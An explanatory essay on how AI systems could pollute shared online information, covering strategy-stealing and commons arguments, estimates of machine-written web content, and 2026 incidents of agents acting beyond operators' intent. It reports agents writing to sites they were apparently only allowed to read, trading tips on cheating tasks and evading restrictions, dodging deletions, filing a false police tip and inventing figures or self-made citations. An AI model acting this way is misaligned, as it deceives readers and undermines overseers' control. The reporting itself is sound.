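# How AI actors outside human control can pollute shared information, and whether it can be fenced off

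## How can an actor with a small share of the world damage the information everyone uses?

Information pollution means adding content that makes the shared information environment less reliable, or harder to use, for everyone else who draws on it. This environment, also called the epistemic commons ("epistemic" means "to do with knowledge"), consists of the web pages, reference works, news reports, forum threads and archives that many parties rely on and nobody owns as a whole. Doctors, voters, journalists and engineers all use it. AI systems use it too, since developers train them on archives of published text and many of them look up documents while answering a question.

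People polluted shared information long before computers existed. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, made this cheaper because they produce fluent text for a very small fraction of what a human writer costs. Machine-written text is text that a language model has generated or substantially edited, whether it is true or false.

People order most of today's polluting content, and any AI system involved does as they ask. A system run by a hostile state or group is a rival actor's AI. An AI actor outside human control, by contrast, is either a system that acts against or beyond its operators' intentions, or an unaligned AI (one whose goals conflict with people's) that holds its own money, computers or other resources. Evidence about such actors is newer and much thinner than evidence about human propagandists and spammers.

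### The argument that a small actor stays small

In 2019, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher (alignment is the work of getting AI systems to do what people want), set out a well-known argument which implies that an unaligned AI with few resources should not matter much. Suppose unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources, and people, helped by AI that serves them, control the other 99%. Whatever plan the unaligned AI finds for turning its 1% into lasting influence, people can divide their share into 99 equal blocks and follow the same plan with each. Each block should then do about as well as the unaligned AI, so people should expect to end up with 99% of the influence. Christiano added that a majority could do even better by working together to shut down the minority's systems.

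The strategy-stealing assumption is that people can copy any such plan and so keep their proportional share of influence. This influence is "flexible", meaning that it would serve many different ends, since people have not yet settled what they want from the long-run future. The name comes from a game theory proof that the second player in certain symmetric games cannot have a guaranteed win, because the first player could use any winning strategy the second player had. Copying a plan does not require spying, only that people's AI be as good at finding plans as the unaligned AI is. Christiano treated the assumption more as a goal than as a fact, and discussed eleven ways it might fail, including persuasion.

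A small share of the world means little influence only if influence depends on what each party holds. That is plausible for land, factories and computers. If everyone's property were perfectly secure, the holders of 99% could mostly ignore the holders of the other 1%.

But nobody owns the shared information environment. A party can post ten thousand invented product reviews without taking anything or breaking into anything, and shoppers will come to the reviews on their own. Copying the polluter doesn't help, because if 99 blocks of honest people also post invented reviews, shoppers face a hundred polluters instead of one.

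A polluter usually depends less on the polluted information than its neighbours do, because it can keep a list of the messages it planted and ignore them, and nobody else has the list. So a defender of Christiano's argument can't usually reply that pollution hurts everyone equally and leaves their shares of the world unchanged. Pollution can also shrink the total payoff, so it doesn't fit the result Christiano relied on. That result, by Jessica Taylor, another alignment researcher, is about games in which the total is fixed, so that one party's loss is another's gain.

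### What kind of commons this is

*The Tragedy of the Commons* (Hardin, 1968) is the classic account of how a shared resource is ruined. Herdsmen graze cattle on a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds an animal receives nearly all the proceeds, a gain of about +1, but bears only a fraction of the −1 in damage from overgrazing, because all the herdsmen share it. Each herdsman therefore keeps adding animals. Pollution follows the same logic, except that the offender puts something into the commons instead of taking something out. He saves the whole cost of cleaning up and bears only a fraction of the harm. Hardin's examples of pollution include messages as well as sewage and radioactive waste, since he also lists "distracting and unpleasant advertising signs".

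Suppose a party accounts for a share *s* of everyone's reliance on the commons and bears the same share of the damage. It profits from polluting whenever its private gain exceeds *s* times the total damage. With half the stake, it stops when the damage reaches twice its gain, but with 1% it carries on until the damage reaches a hundred times its gain. So although the unaligned AI in Christiano's example is harmless because it is small, being small removes its reason for restraint in Hardin's. If the polluter hardly uses the commons, *s* is close to zero, and if it is hostile, it may count other people's losses as a benefit.

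Hardin also saw that property rights largely prevent overgrazing but do little for pollution. A herdsman who owns the pasture bears the loss if he ruins it, but air and water "cannot readily be fenced". Ownership can even encourage pollution, because a factory owner whose land extends to the middle of a stream has trouble seeing what is wrong with muddying the water as it flows past. Hardin later wrote in Econlib's encyclopedia entry *The Tragedy of the Commons* that "a single nonangel in the commons spoils the environment for all". The nonangel gains an advantage over better-behaved users, and some of them start to behave the same way when they see that they are losing out. A publisher of careful product reviews faces the temptation to invent reviews when it sees invented ones win the traffic.

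The pasture analogy fails in one respect, because grazing uses up the grass, while a million people can read an encyclopedia article without changing it. Readers use up their own attention and the time it takes to check things.

Levy (2018) argues in *Taking responsibility for health in an epistemically polluted environment* that the problem is too much information. A search for "should I vaccinate my child?" returned nearly 6,000 hits, and the first page mixed government-linked sites and journalism with a parents' forum and anti-vaccination campaigners. Few parents can test the claims themselves, so they have to judge the people making them. Philosophers have proposed five signs of expertise: credentials, track record, skill in argument, intellectual honesty and agreement with the consensus of other experts. Most people know these signs, but charlatans know them too and can pass as experts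 by imitating them.

Levy's examples involve institutions. A small group of doctors founded the American College of Pediatricians to promote socially conservative views, and when it issued a statement in 2016, many people took it for the profession's position, which the much larger American Academy of Pediatrics represents. Drug companies worked with the publisher Elsevier to produce promotional publications that looked like peer-reviewed journals. When the deception came out, it lowered the standing of Elsevier's real journals and of academic journals in general.

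The damage has two parts: the ratio of reliable to unreliable messages falls, and telling them apart becomes harder. That difficulty also hurts honest publishers, because readers begin to doubt them. *The Ethics of Cognitive Security* (Buzzell, 2023) describes a similar case from ecology. Honeybees find flowers by scent, and nitrogen oxides in diesel exhaust, even in fairly small quantities, disrupt the blend of odours that the bees have learned. The flowers are still there, but the bees can no longer find them, and both populations decline.

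### Where the terms come from, and what counts as a pollutant

Joshi, in *Why It's OK to Speak Your Mind*, defines the epistemic commons as the stock of evidence, ideas and perspectives that are alive in a community. It is a commons, on this account, because people divide up the work of knowing things. Most people believe they understand how a zipper works, but many find they cannot explain it when a psychologist asks. They are confident because they live among people who do know and can quickly look up the answer. Joshi worries that when social pressure makes people keep evidence to themselves, even someone who weighs the remaining evidence perfectly rationally gets a warped picture. The Consilience Project (2021), a publisher of essays on democracy and technology, uses the phrase more broadly to include the norms and institutions through which a public comes to accept facts as true.

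The idea of "epistemic pollution" comes from the study of how minds evolved. Buzzell finds it in work that the philosopher Kim Sterelny published in 2003. In *The Evolution of the Human Mind*, Browne reviews that work and explains that an animal would do best if the facts it needed were freely available, but rivals hide information and send deceptive signals. Every animal would gain from an honest environment, but each would gain even more by deceiving the others while they stayed honest. Economists call this structure a prisoner's dilemma. Browne adds that deception depends on honest signals and loses its force if it drives them out. For example, an edible moth can protect itself by wearing the colours of a toxic moth only as long as those colours generally do indicate poison.

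In 2018, writers extended the term from moths to experts. Ryan (2018), in *Epistemic environmentalism*, proposed a public register of polluters that would list experts and certain institutions if they gave dishonest testimony, and Levy's article on health came out the same year. Others have since applied the term to AI. Hopke (2026), in *Stemming the Flood of Information Pollution*, wants people to call all AI-made images, videos and other "slop" information pollution, partly because the label would also remind them of the environmental harm from running the models. Labelling content by how it was made is easy, but it counts accurate machine-written text as pollution too. Labelling it by its effect on other users is harder but more useful for judging harm, and it allows for quite different kinds of pollutants.

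False content is the obvious one: an invented quotation, a fake trial result, a report of an event that did not happen.

Manipulative content can consist entirely of true statements. Levy's later book, *Bad Beliefs*, describes how tobacco companies paid university scientists for often sound research on real but rare causes of cancer, because it drew attention away from smoking. The book also reports 2019 modelling by Cailin O'Connor and James Weatherall. Even good experiments sometimes give misleading results by chance, and in the model a propagandist funds or promotes only well-conducted studies, choosing those that happen to mislead. A fact-checker who reviewed these studies one at a time would find nothing to correct. Policy makers who listen to the propagandist can grow steadily more confident of a false view while the scientists converge on the true one, even when the policy makers also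 hear from the scientists directly. Small studies work best for the propagandist because misleading chance results are more common in them.

Machine-written content of no stated origin is the most disputable of the three, because a given item may be accurate and harmless. But a long, orderly, well-referenced article used to be weak evidence that somebody had spent days on the subject, and it no longer is. Acquier and Cossey (2025), in *Generative AI, Academic Deepfakes, and Epistemic Pollution*, start from a pseudo-scientific article that lists the chatbot Grok 3 as a co-author, and argue that such tools make fake scholarship cheaper, more widely available and harder to detect. Readers who cannot tell whether anyone checked a text must either check it themselves or trust it less, even when it is accurate. The definition does not settle whether machine-written text is less accurate on average,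 which has to be measured.

### How planted reports dilute evidence

Suppose honest sources report an event 90% of the time when it happened and 10% of the time when it did not. A report is then nine times as likely if the event happened as if it did not, so by Bayes' rule a reader who sees one should multiply the odds of the event by 9. A reader who started at odds of 1 to 1, a probability of 50%, moves to 9 to 1, or 90%.

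Now let a fraction *q* of the sources report the event whatever happened. The chance of a report is (1−*q*)×0.9 + *q* if the event happened and (1−*q*)×0.1 + *q* if it did not, and the factor by which a report multiplies the odds is the first of these divided by the second:

((1−*q*)×0.9 + *q*) / ((1−*q*)×0.1 + *q*)

| Share of sources that report regardless (*q*) | Factor by which one report multiplies the odds | Where a reader who began at 50% should end | Chance of a report when nothing happened |
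|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9 | 90% | 10% |
| 1% | 8.3 | 89% | 11% |
| 10% | 4.8 | 83% | 19% |
| 50% | 1.7 | 63% | 55% |

The honest sources are equally reliable in the top and bottom rows. A reader who knows *q* can still reason correctly but needs more reports to reach the same confidence. When *q* is 50%, four reports from sources picked independently carry about as much weight as one did before. A reader who does not know *q* and keeps multiplying by 9 is worse off, because when nothing has happened, that reader meets a false report 55% of the time instead of 10% and believes it just as firmly. The philosopher Adam Carter addressed both situations in a talk summarised in the University of Glasgow's *Information Integrity Insights Sessions* (2026). He offered a formula for weighing truth-seeking against error-avoidance when the level of pollution is known, and a more cautious strategy of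 indirect inquiry, without early commitment, when it is not.

In this example, a source's silence is as good a sign as before that the event did not happen, because the planted sources always report the event. But there are fewer silent sources to find.

The damage also begins at once, since no level of *q* is safe in the calculation above. Raising *q* from zero to 10% cuts the factor from 9 to 4.8, and raising it further to 50% cuts the factor only to 1.7. Discussions of pollution often focus on thresholds. Buzzell draws on the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, who described pollution as an accumulative harm, in which each contribution adds little or nothing until the total passes some level. Thresholds matter here when somebody has to act, such as an editor who will publish only at 85% confidence or higher. If that editor starts from even odds, a single report is enough when *q* is 1% but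 not when it is 10%.

The quantity *q* is a share of messages, not of wealth, so a small party can raise it without owning more of the world. Suppose the party with 1% and the party with 99% both spend all they have on reports about a single event. If every report costs the same, *q* is 1% and the factor is still 8.3. If a planted report costs a tenth as much as an honest one, the small party puts out 10 reports for every 99 honest ones, which makes *q* about 9% and the factor about 5. At a hundredth of the cost, it puts out 100 for every 99, which makes *q* about 50% and the factor 1.7.

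An honest report may well cost more to produce than a false one because someone has to find out what happened. Language models have made writing cheap for honest and dishonest parties alike, but they do much less to reduce the cost of sending someone to look. Rewriting a true report many times also adds no new observations.

The relevant *q* is the polluter's share of the messages readers actually see, which can be smaller or larger than its money alone would suggest. It can be smaller because search engines, editors and moderators discard a great deal, and one report in a national newspaper may reach more people than ten thousand obscure web pages. A small party can therefore cheaply produce a large share of the text that exists, but its share of what people read depends on how much gets through these filters. It can be larger because the polluter chooses the subject. A party that could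 never supply 1% of everything written about a presidential election can easily supply half of what exists about a candidate for county judge or a rarely prescribed drug, where twenty planted pages may be enough to match all the honest ones.

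## How much of the web is already machine-written, and is it less reliable for that?

Estimates from 2026 of how much of the web is machine-written run from a tenth to a half. Much of the spread comes from counting different things, such as every page in an archive or only new articles. All the estimates depend on detectors, programs that estimate whether a text is machine-written. Detectors mislabel some human writing as machine-written and some machine writing as human.

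### Estimating a share with an imperfect detector

A detector's sensitivity is the share of machine-written texts it catches, and its false positive rate is the share of human texts it wrongly flags. Even a low false positive rate matters while most text is still human. *DeGenTWeb* (He, Ardi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which 5% of websites are mostly machine-written and a detector wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Even if the detector catches every machine-written site, roughly one in six of its flags is wrong.

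A verdict on a single page is therefore shaky, but a researcher who knows both rates can correct a count over many pages. If θ is the true machine-written share, then

flagged share = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × false positive rate

and so

θ = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

The share of pages a detector flags can be too high when machine-written text is rare and too low when it is common. For example, a detector might catch 72% of machine-written pages and wrongly flag 4.5% of human-written ones. If it flags 10% of all pages, the true share is only about 8%. If it flags 25%, the true share is about 30%, because it has missed more machine-written pages than it has wrongly flagged human-written ones.

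Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) made a much more elaborate version of this correction in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They sampled 5,118,347 pages from 71 snapshots that Common Crawl, a nonprofit that archives the public web, took between January 2019 and August 2026. To measure false positives, they used the 30 snapshots from before 2022, when language models had written so little of the web that nearly every page flagged as machine-written had to be a mistake. They had set their main detector, an open version of a program called Pangram, to flag 1% of the human texts in standard test collections. It flagged 4.5% of the pre-2022 pages written only in English and 28.5% of those that mixed English with another language.

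They then ran a newer, commercial version of Pangram on 20,100 of the old pages to check that these flags were mistakes. It flagged two, neither of them among the 1,593 that the open version had flagged. To measure how much machine-written text the detector catches, they used test collections containing texts of known origin. The open version caught 72% of the fully machine-written English texts in one large collection, but only 36% of those in other languages.

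After correction, Visokay and colleagues estimate that 23.6% of pages contained machine-generated or machine-edited text in August 2026. The 95% credible interval, which has a 95% probability of containing the true share under their model, is 22.9% to 24.4%. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

The real uncertainty is wider than that interval. Nobody has a large supply of recent web pages known to be written by humans, so a rise in flags since 2021 could mean more machine-written text or more false alarms. Visokay and colleagues assumed in their model that the detectors' error rates shifted once, after 2021, and then stayed constant. Fifteen of the 17 versions they fitted share this assumption and also let the machine-written share change over time, and these gave estimates between 22.3% and 24.2%. A version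 with no shift in the error rates gave 27.7%, though it fits the data much worse. In a smaller pilot, they let the error rates drift continuously, and the estimate ranged from 9% to 22%, depending on how much drift they allowed.

A second, unrelated detector could in principle distinguish between the two explanations. Visokay and colleagues ran one called Binoculars on the English pages, but in the latest snapshots it flagged only 8% to 13% of the pages that Pangram had flagged and added little information. The figure of about a quarter depends mostly on Pangram, and on the assumption that its error rates have been stable since 2022.

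### Why the estimates run from 10% to 50%

For Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran the same open version of Pangram on 10,000 randomly chosen English pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots. Pangram flagged 10% of the pages from July 2026. It flagged 35% of the dated pages published after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date in their code.

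Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, studied only new web pages, meaning those the Internet Archive, a digital library, first saved between August 2022 and May 2025. They took at most one page per site, and from each English page they kept the longest paragraph if it had at least 100 words. By mid-2025, the commercial version of Pangram classified about 35% of the sites as machine-generated or machine-assisted.

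The highest figure comes from Graphite, a marketing agency. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* covers 55,400 English-language articles, including list-style ones, with publication dates. Graphite averaged the results of three commercial detectors and found that about half of new articles were primarily machine-written.

| Source | What it counted | Corrected for detector errors? | Machine-written share |
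|---|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages, July 2026 | No | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Dated English pages published since ChatGPT, July 2026 | No | 35% |
| He, Ardi and colleagues | English sites that are mostly machine-written, January to July 2026 | No, but very few false positives | 20.9% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in all languages with at least 500 characters of main text, August 2026 | Yes | 23.6% |
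| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly archived English sites, mid-2025 | No | 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles, early 2026 | No | 50% |

The age of pages explains much of why the same detector flags 10% of all English pages but 35% of recent ones. A snapshot of the web includes pages that people wrote long before ChatGPT existed, which lower the overall share. Dolezal and colleagues also found 35%, but the match offers limited reassurance because the two figures are a year apart and, as Pew Research Center points out, pages with dates are not a random subset of the web.

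Visokay and colleagues found machine-written text on 32.8% of English-only pages and 17.0% of pages with no English, so a study confined to English should report a higher share than their overall figure. Bestvater and colleagues studied only English pages but report a much lower share, 10%. Part of the reason is the kind of page they counted. Search Engine Journal, a trade publication, notes that their sample included forums, homepages and category pages, where people have less use for a language model than in articles. Visokay and colleagues removed menus and other standard text, then dropped any page with fewer than 500 characters left. They calculate that without these steps their detector would flag roughly 13% to 19% of English pages. They describe that range as bracketing the 10%, but all of it is above 10%, so some of the gap remains unexplained.

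Sampling one page per site also matters, because it gives a dog-walking business the same weight as a national newspaper with a million pages. Small, little-known sites make up nearly all domains, and Visokay and colleagues found the most machine-written text on those sites.

The studies also disagree about the trend. Graphite found that the machine-written share of new articles has stayed near 50% since early 2025, while Visokay and colleagues found that the share of all pages has been rising faster since then. A steady flow of new articles, half of them machine-written, would keep raising the total share as old pages disappear, but the rise should slow as that share approaches half. The acceleration must therefore come from other kinds of page, machine editing of existing pages, faster turnover, or a change in the detector's errors that the model missed. Differing definitions also make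 the studies harder to compare. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) cautions that many articles are now neither purely human nor purely AI work. Graphite mostly counts articles in which machine-written text predominates, whereas Visokay and colleagues also count pages that a person wrote and a language model revised.

All but one of these estimates use Pangram in some form, so a blind spot in Pangram would affect nearly all of them. The exception is by He, Ardi and colleagues, who used Binoculars and judged whole sites instead of single pages. They scored 15 pages of continuous prose from each site and classified the site by the spread of the scores, so mistakes on individual pages largely cancelled out. The method was wrong on 0.12% of sites archived in 2014, which people must have written. By this measure, the share of sites that were mostly machine-written rose from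 2.0% in late 2022 to 20.9% in the first seven months of 2026. They call this a lower bound because Binoculars misses text from the newest models. Their result is good evidence that the rise is not just an error in Pangram, though none of these methods would count machine-written text made to evade detectors.

### Where the text is, and who orders it

The previous section's calculation of how planted reports dilute evidence depends on the reports readers see, not on all the reports that exist. Machine-written text is most common on the sites with the fewest links to them. Visokay and colleagues ranked domains by PageRank, a score that rises with the number and importance of the sites linking to a domain. In August 2026, 11.6% of pages on the few hundred top-ranked domains, which include Wikimedia and the European Union's site, contained machine-written text, compared with 27.5% on the lowest-ranked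 domains, such as a Swedish rabbit breeder's. The share was 29.5% on .com addresses and about 6% on .gov and .edu addresses.

Someone following links at random would spend about 30% of the time on the top domains, which hold only about 4% of the pages, and would meet less machine-written text than the overall figure suggests. Most people use search engines, however, and the evidence there is mixed. In 2025, He, Ardi and colleagues put 10,000 how-to questions to Bing. Mostly machine-written sites made up 13.6% of the results they could classify, and at least one such site appeared in the top 20 for about two-thirds of the questions. Graphite says that machine-written articles largely do not show up in Google or ChatGPT.

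Newspapers fall somewhere in between. For *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), Russell, Karpinska and colleagues ran Pangram on 186,000 articles that 1,500 American papers published online in the summer of 2025. It labelled about 9% as partly or wholly machine-written. The share was 1.7% at papers with a circulation above 100,000. We can learn little about social media from these studies, because Common Crawl cannot reach pages behind a login and detectors are unreliable on short posts.

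As far as anyone can tell, people commissioned nearly all of this text, usually for money. Graphite describes companies that publish machine-written articles to attract visitors because human writers cost hundreds of dollars an article. He, Ardi and colleagues found that mostly machine-written sites are more likely than others to sell something and less likely to seek subscribers, and that many of them share an owner. Dolezal and colleagues attribute the growth mainly to economic incentives rather than any coordinated plan. Detectors cannot identify who ordered a text, so these counts could not reveal an AI system that published on its own initiative, although ordinary commerce is enough to explain them.

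The counts also measure how text was written, not whether it is true. The 23.6% includes a page of correct prices that a hairdresser asked a chatbot to tidy up, but omits lies that a propagandist typed by hand.

### Testing for damage

Dolezal and colleagues then tested six feared effects of machine-written text. For each of 33 monthly samples, they calculated the level of machine writing and a measure of each effect, then checked whether the two rose and fell together. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect linear relation in which both rise together, and 0 would mean no linear relation. The p-value is the chance of seeing a correlation at least that strong if there were no real relation, and they counted anything below 0.05 as significant.

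| Feared effect | Monthly measure | Correlation with machine writing | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages become more alike in meaning | Average similarity between pairs of pages, after a program has turned each page's meaning into a list of numbers | 0.47 | 0.004 |
| More false claims | Share of extracted claims that human fact-checkers refuted | −0.19 | 0.27 |
| A more cheerful tone | Share of pages that a sentiment classifier labelled positive | 0.56 | 0.0003 |
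| Fewer links to sources | Outbound links per 1,000 words | −0.12 | 0.48 |
| More words with less content | How far the compression program gzip could shrink the text | −0.02 | 0.89 |
| Everyone writes in the same style | Overlap between pages in the three-character sequences they contain | 0.24 | 0.17 |

The findings on meaning and tone are fairly solid. Both remain statistically significant after correcting for six tests. Monthly correlations are weak evidence, because any two things that grew between 2022 and 2025 will correlate, but Dolezal and colleagues also compared the pages directly. Machine-written pages were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than other pages were, and their average positive-sentiment score was about twice as high. Loss of variety matters to readers and may also affect later AI models trained on these pages.

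The study found no significant link between machine writing and false claims, although most of the American adults in an accompanying survey believed they were running into more false information as AI content spread. How much this result shows depends on how large an effect had to be for the test to detect it.

For the fact-checking, GPT-4o-mini, a language model, extracted up to five checkable claims from each page. Fifty people recruited online then looked for evidence and marked each claim as supported, refuted, conflicting or lacking evidence. Each person took five pages, so they covered at most 250, or fewer than eight a month. Each month's error rate therefore came from about 40 claims at most.

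If 5% of the claims on human-written pages were false, and 10% of those on machine-written pages, the overall error rate would rise from 5% to about 6.8% as the machine-written share climbed from zero to 35%. With only 40 claims a month, chance alone would typically move the monthly rate by 3.4 points in either direction, about twice the rise. The expected correlation would be around 0.15, but with 33 months of data it would have to reach about 0.34 to be significant. The test would therefore usually have missed the effect if machine-written pages were wrong twice as often as human ones, though on the same rough assumptions it would probably have caught it if they were wrong five times as often. The study is decent evidence against a large rise in false claims by mid-2025, but very weak evidence that machine-written text is as accurate as human text.

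The scoring also has a gap, because it counted only refuted claims as errors. An invented detail that nobody could check was recorded as lacking evidence and did not raise the error rate.

The null result on style is weak for a different reason. The test used three-character sequences, which reflect spelling and subject matter as much as style, and the correlation did point towards convergence. Bestvater and colleagues instead counted specific habits on pages published since ChatGPT's release. Between 2023 and 2026, em dashes became about twice as frequent, and Oxford commas (the comma before "and" in a list) rose by 63%. Some stylistic habits are therefore spreading, even if overall style has not measurably converged.

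Russell and colleagues, some of whom work for the company behind Pangram, tested accuracy more directly by comparing machine-written and human-written newspaper articles. They found hallucinated claims, meaning falsehoods of the sort that language models make up, in 41% of the articles that Pangram labelled as machine-written. Such articles were 8.2 times as likely as human-written news to contain them. Part of this gap may have another cause, since machine writing was more common at small local papers, which may also have fewer editors to catch mistakes. But the gap is large, and readers had little chance to allow for it because only seven of the 200 flagged articles that the researchers examined by hand disclosed any use of AI.

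Both findings can be true. A newspaper article with invented details usually replaces one a reporter had checked, so accuracy falls. But much of the commercial web was carelessly written long before language models, and a machine-written page of product tips may replace a human-written page that was no better. In that case, the web's average error rate would hardly change, even as the sources people had most reason to trust got worse.

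## What have AI systems published without their operators' intent?

An investigator has to know what an AI system's operators asked for to show that it published something they did not want. No detector can reveal that, and often only the operators have the record. The documented cases are few, and nearly all date from 2026. They involve agents, which are language models that use tools such as a web browser to carry out a task over many steps with little human direction.

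In the best-documented case, outside researchers published the agents' posts and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, confirmed that the agents were its own.

### The wiki incident

DseWiki is a German-language wiki for programmers. It had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Between late May and late June 2026, OpenAI's agents added roughly 17,000 posts.

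OpenAI had given the agents timed tasks that involved looking things up on the web. The researchers who found the posts believe the agents were allowed to read web pages but not to write on them. The questions were obscure, such as how common cancer is in Iowa. Different groups of agents worked through the questions in several rounds, so an answer one group found could save the next group time. The agents left such answers on the wiki, with links to the sources.

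The agents also left advice for one another on how to cheat at some tasks, get past OpenAI's restrictions and hide what they were doing. They posted under more than 3,700 names, about half of which suggested a connection with OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher". Agents also impersonated the site's owners, according to a summary by Thomas Larsen, one of the researchers, quoted in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Some agents tried to tamper with the site. Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London called this attempted hacking, but OpenAI disputed that description.

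Mowshowitz dates the first probe of a wiki to 11 May and the first successful post on DseWiki to 24 May. Activity peaked between 16 and 22 June, while the wiki's volunteer moderator was deleting the agents' pages. The agents responded by creating backup pages. In the Reuters report *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, Seetharaman and Satter quote a post from 19 June in which an agent observed that the deletions were in alphabetical order. The agent gave the others the name of a replacement page beginning with "ZZZ", which an alphabetical sweep would reach last.

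On 21 June, visitors from OpenAI's network in San Francisco began browsing the wiki at the pace of a person. The editing nearly stopped the next day, though tbreak, a technology site, notes that a few edits continued into early July. About two months passed between the first probe and the last edit, but the agents wrote nearly everything in the four weeks after 24 May, at close to 600 posts a day. This is why the activity lasts two months in some accounts and one month in others.

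The Nightingale Collective, a small group of researchers, found the posts in late August while searching the web for signs of unauthorised agent activity. According to Mowshowitz, they searched partly by asking one of OpenAI's own models where it would look for message boards if it went rogue. The group rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history and published them on 4 September.

At that point the evidence that the agents belonged to OpenAI was strong but circumstantial. Anybody can type "OpenAIResearcher" into a name field. About 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft's Azure cloud service, which OpenAI sometimes uses, as do many other companies. The visits from OpenAI's network, followed within a day by the end of the editing, were stronger evidence. On 5 September OpenAI confirmed that the agents were its own in a statement that referred to "the 'wiki incident,' where our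 agents wrote to several internet sites". Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* prints the statement in full. The company said it had regarded the episode as misalignment, meaning that a system pursues something its makers did not intend, and as similar to examples it had already described in its research. It also promised a framework for disclosing such incidents.

Sydney Von Arx, who leads the Nightingale group, said, "It seems extremely unlikely that OpenAI wanted them to do this." OpenAI conceded this by using the word misalignment. But the agents were working on tasks that OpenAI had set, and Larsen describes them as intensely focused on succeeding at those tasks. Nobody has shown that they had any further goal, or money or computers of their own.

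### How many posts, and on how many sites?

Other people began searching within hours of the first report. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, gave the published posts to his own AI agent and had it look elsewhere for the same odd names and phrases, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web*. Volunteers gathered in an online chat group called Swarmchasers. Within a week, several different totals were circulating. Satter and Seetharaman compared the findings of six investigators or groups in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*.

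| What was counted | Total | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' edits on DseWiki, first press report | More than 15,000 | Seetharaman and Satter |
| Agents' posts on DseWiki | About 17,000 | SiliconANGLE |
| Agents' posts on all sites in the researchers' report | About 18,000 | SiliconANGLE |
| Sites with likely agent activity, Swarmchasers | At least 14 | Axios |
| Previously undisclosed sites, Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI | 18 | Satter and Seetharaman |
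| Previously unreported sites, Von Arx's group | 23 | Satter and Seetharaman |

The post counts are compatible. The first is a minimum, and the 18,000 figure is higher than the 17,000 because it includes posts on other sites, among them Uncyclopedia, a parody of Wikipedia. DseWiki therefore held about 94% of the posts in the researchers' report.

The site counts are less certain. They come from overlapping lists, so adding them would count many sites twice. The investigators mostly looked for text or usernames that also appeared on DseWiki, or for work on the same obscure questions. These methods can miss sites and produce false matches. Every investigator who spoke to Reuters agreed that the total was above 10. The evidence for a higher total is weaker, because most of the finds consist of a handful of posts, many lack independent confirmation, and volunteers have not traced most of the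 new sites to any company.

Many of the sites were small and old. Between May and July, agents made close to 30 edits to a site that a high school teacher in Massachusetts had set up in 2008 for an advanced chemistry course, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*. Agents exchanged more than 100 messages about the Iowa cancer question on sites for sharing snippets of text. At Vanderbilt University, they requested the address of a single campus news item tens of thousands of times. The requests filled a public usage log with the agents' queries about crime data and exposed somebody's access key. They would also have made the news item look far more popular than it was to anyone using the log to check what people were reading.

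The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, searched its own sites after these reports and published the results on 5 October. It believes OpenAI ran the agents it found, which is a weaker attribution than OpenAI's own admission about DseWiki. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, writes that the agents attempted to edit Wikipedia pages. But according to the foundation's statement, which Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) quotes at length, almost all the edits were tests in "sandbox" areas, where editors practise, and none appeared on pages that general readers see. A few edits changed the settings of a citation tool, which the foundation considers potentially malicious attempts to misuse it. Wikipedia allows bots if their owners disclose them and the volunteer editors approve, but nobody had asked for approval.

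The agents also placed a heavy load on Wikimedia's servers, making millions of automated requests and hundreds of thousands of queries to Wikidata, its database of facts. The foundation says this traffic may have contributed to a partial outage of Wikidata's query service in May. An outage makes shared information harder to use even if every entry in the database stays correct.

What the agents published probably misled readers very little. On DseWiki, they made more than 99.8% of all edits since about 2016, but hardly anyone was reading the wiki, so the agents' share of what people read barely changed. The measurable harm was the work of removing the posts and the strain on public services.

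### What developers have found in their own records

Developers can compare what an agent did with what they told it to do, so their reports are good evidence that an action was unintended. But the reports are a poor basis for estimating how often unintended actions happen, because developers decide where to look and which cases to publish.

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that during tests and internal work, its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic described the effects as minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

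One of those actions is the clearest example so far of an agent sending false information to people whose job is to act on it. In July, a small model called Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website that collects information on unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, so it seems not to have harmed any investigation. But a tip line is far more vulnerable to false information than a dormant wiki. It may receive only a few messages about an old case, so a handful of false tips could outnumber the real ones, and each plausible tip can take a detective hours to check.

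OpenAI published six cases of its own on 17 September, under its new disclosure framework. One model invented earnings figures for a California county when it could not find them (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). In another case, agents had instructions to use only the files on their own computers, but they uploaded files to public websites when they could not open each other's.

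In a third case, a model had solved a problem by writing a program, but its instructions also required a citation to a web page. It had no page to cite, so it uploaded a file and cited that. The answer may well have been correct, but the citation was misleading because readers take a citation to mean that somebody else reported the same thing, and here the model had produced both the answer and the source. In terms of the earlier calculation, a reader would multiply the odds twice for a single report. OpenAI says this has happened several times, starting no later than October 2025, but gives no rate.

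### Agents that answer to one person

The evidence is weaker when the operator is a private individual, because there may be no company records and the operator may have reasons to play down their role.

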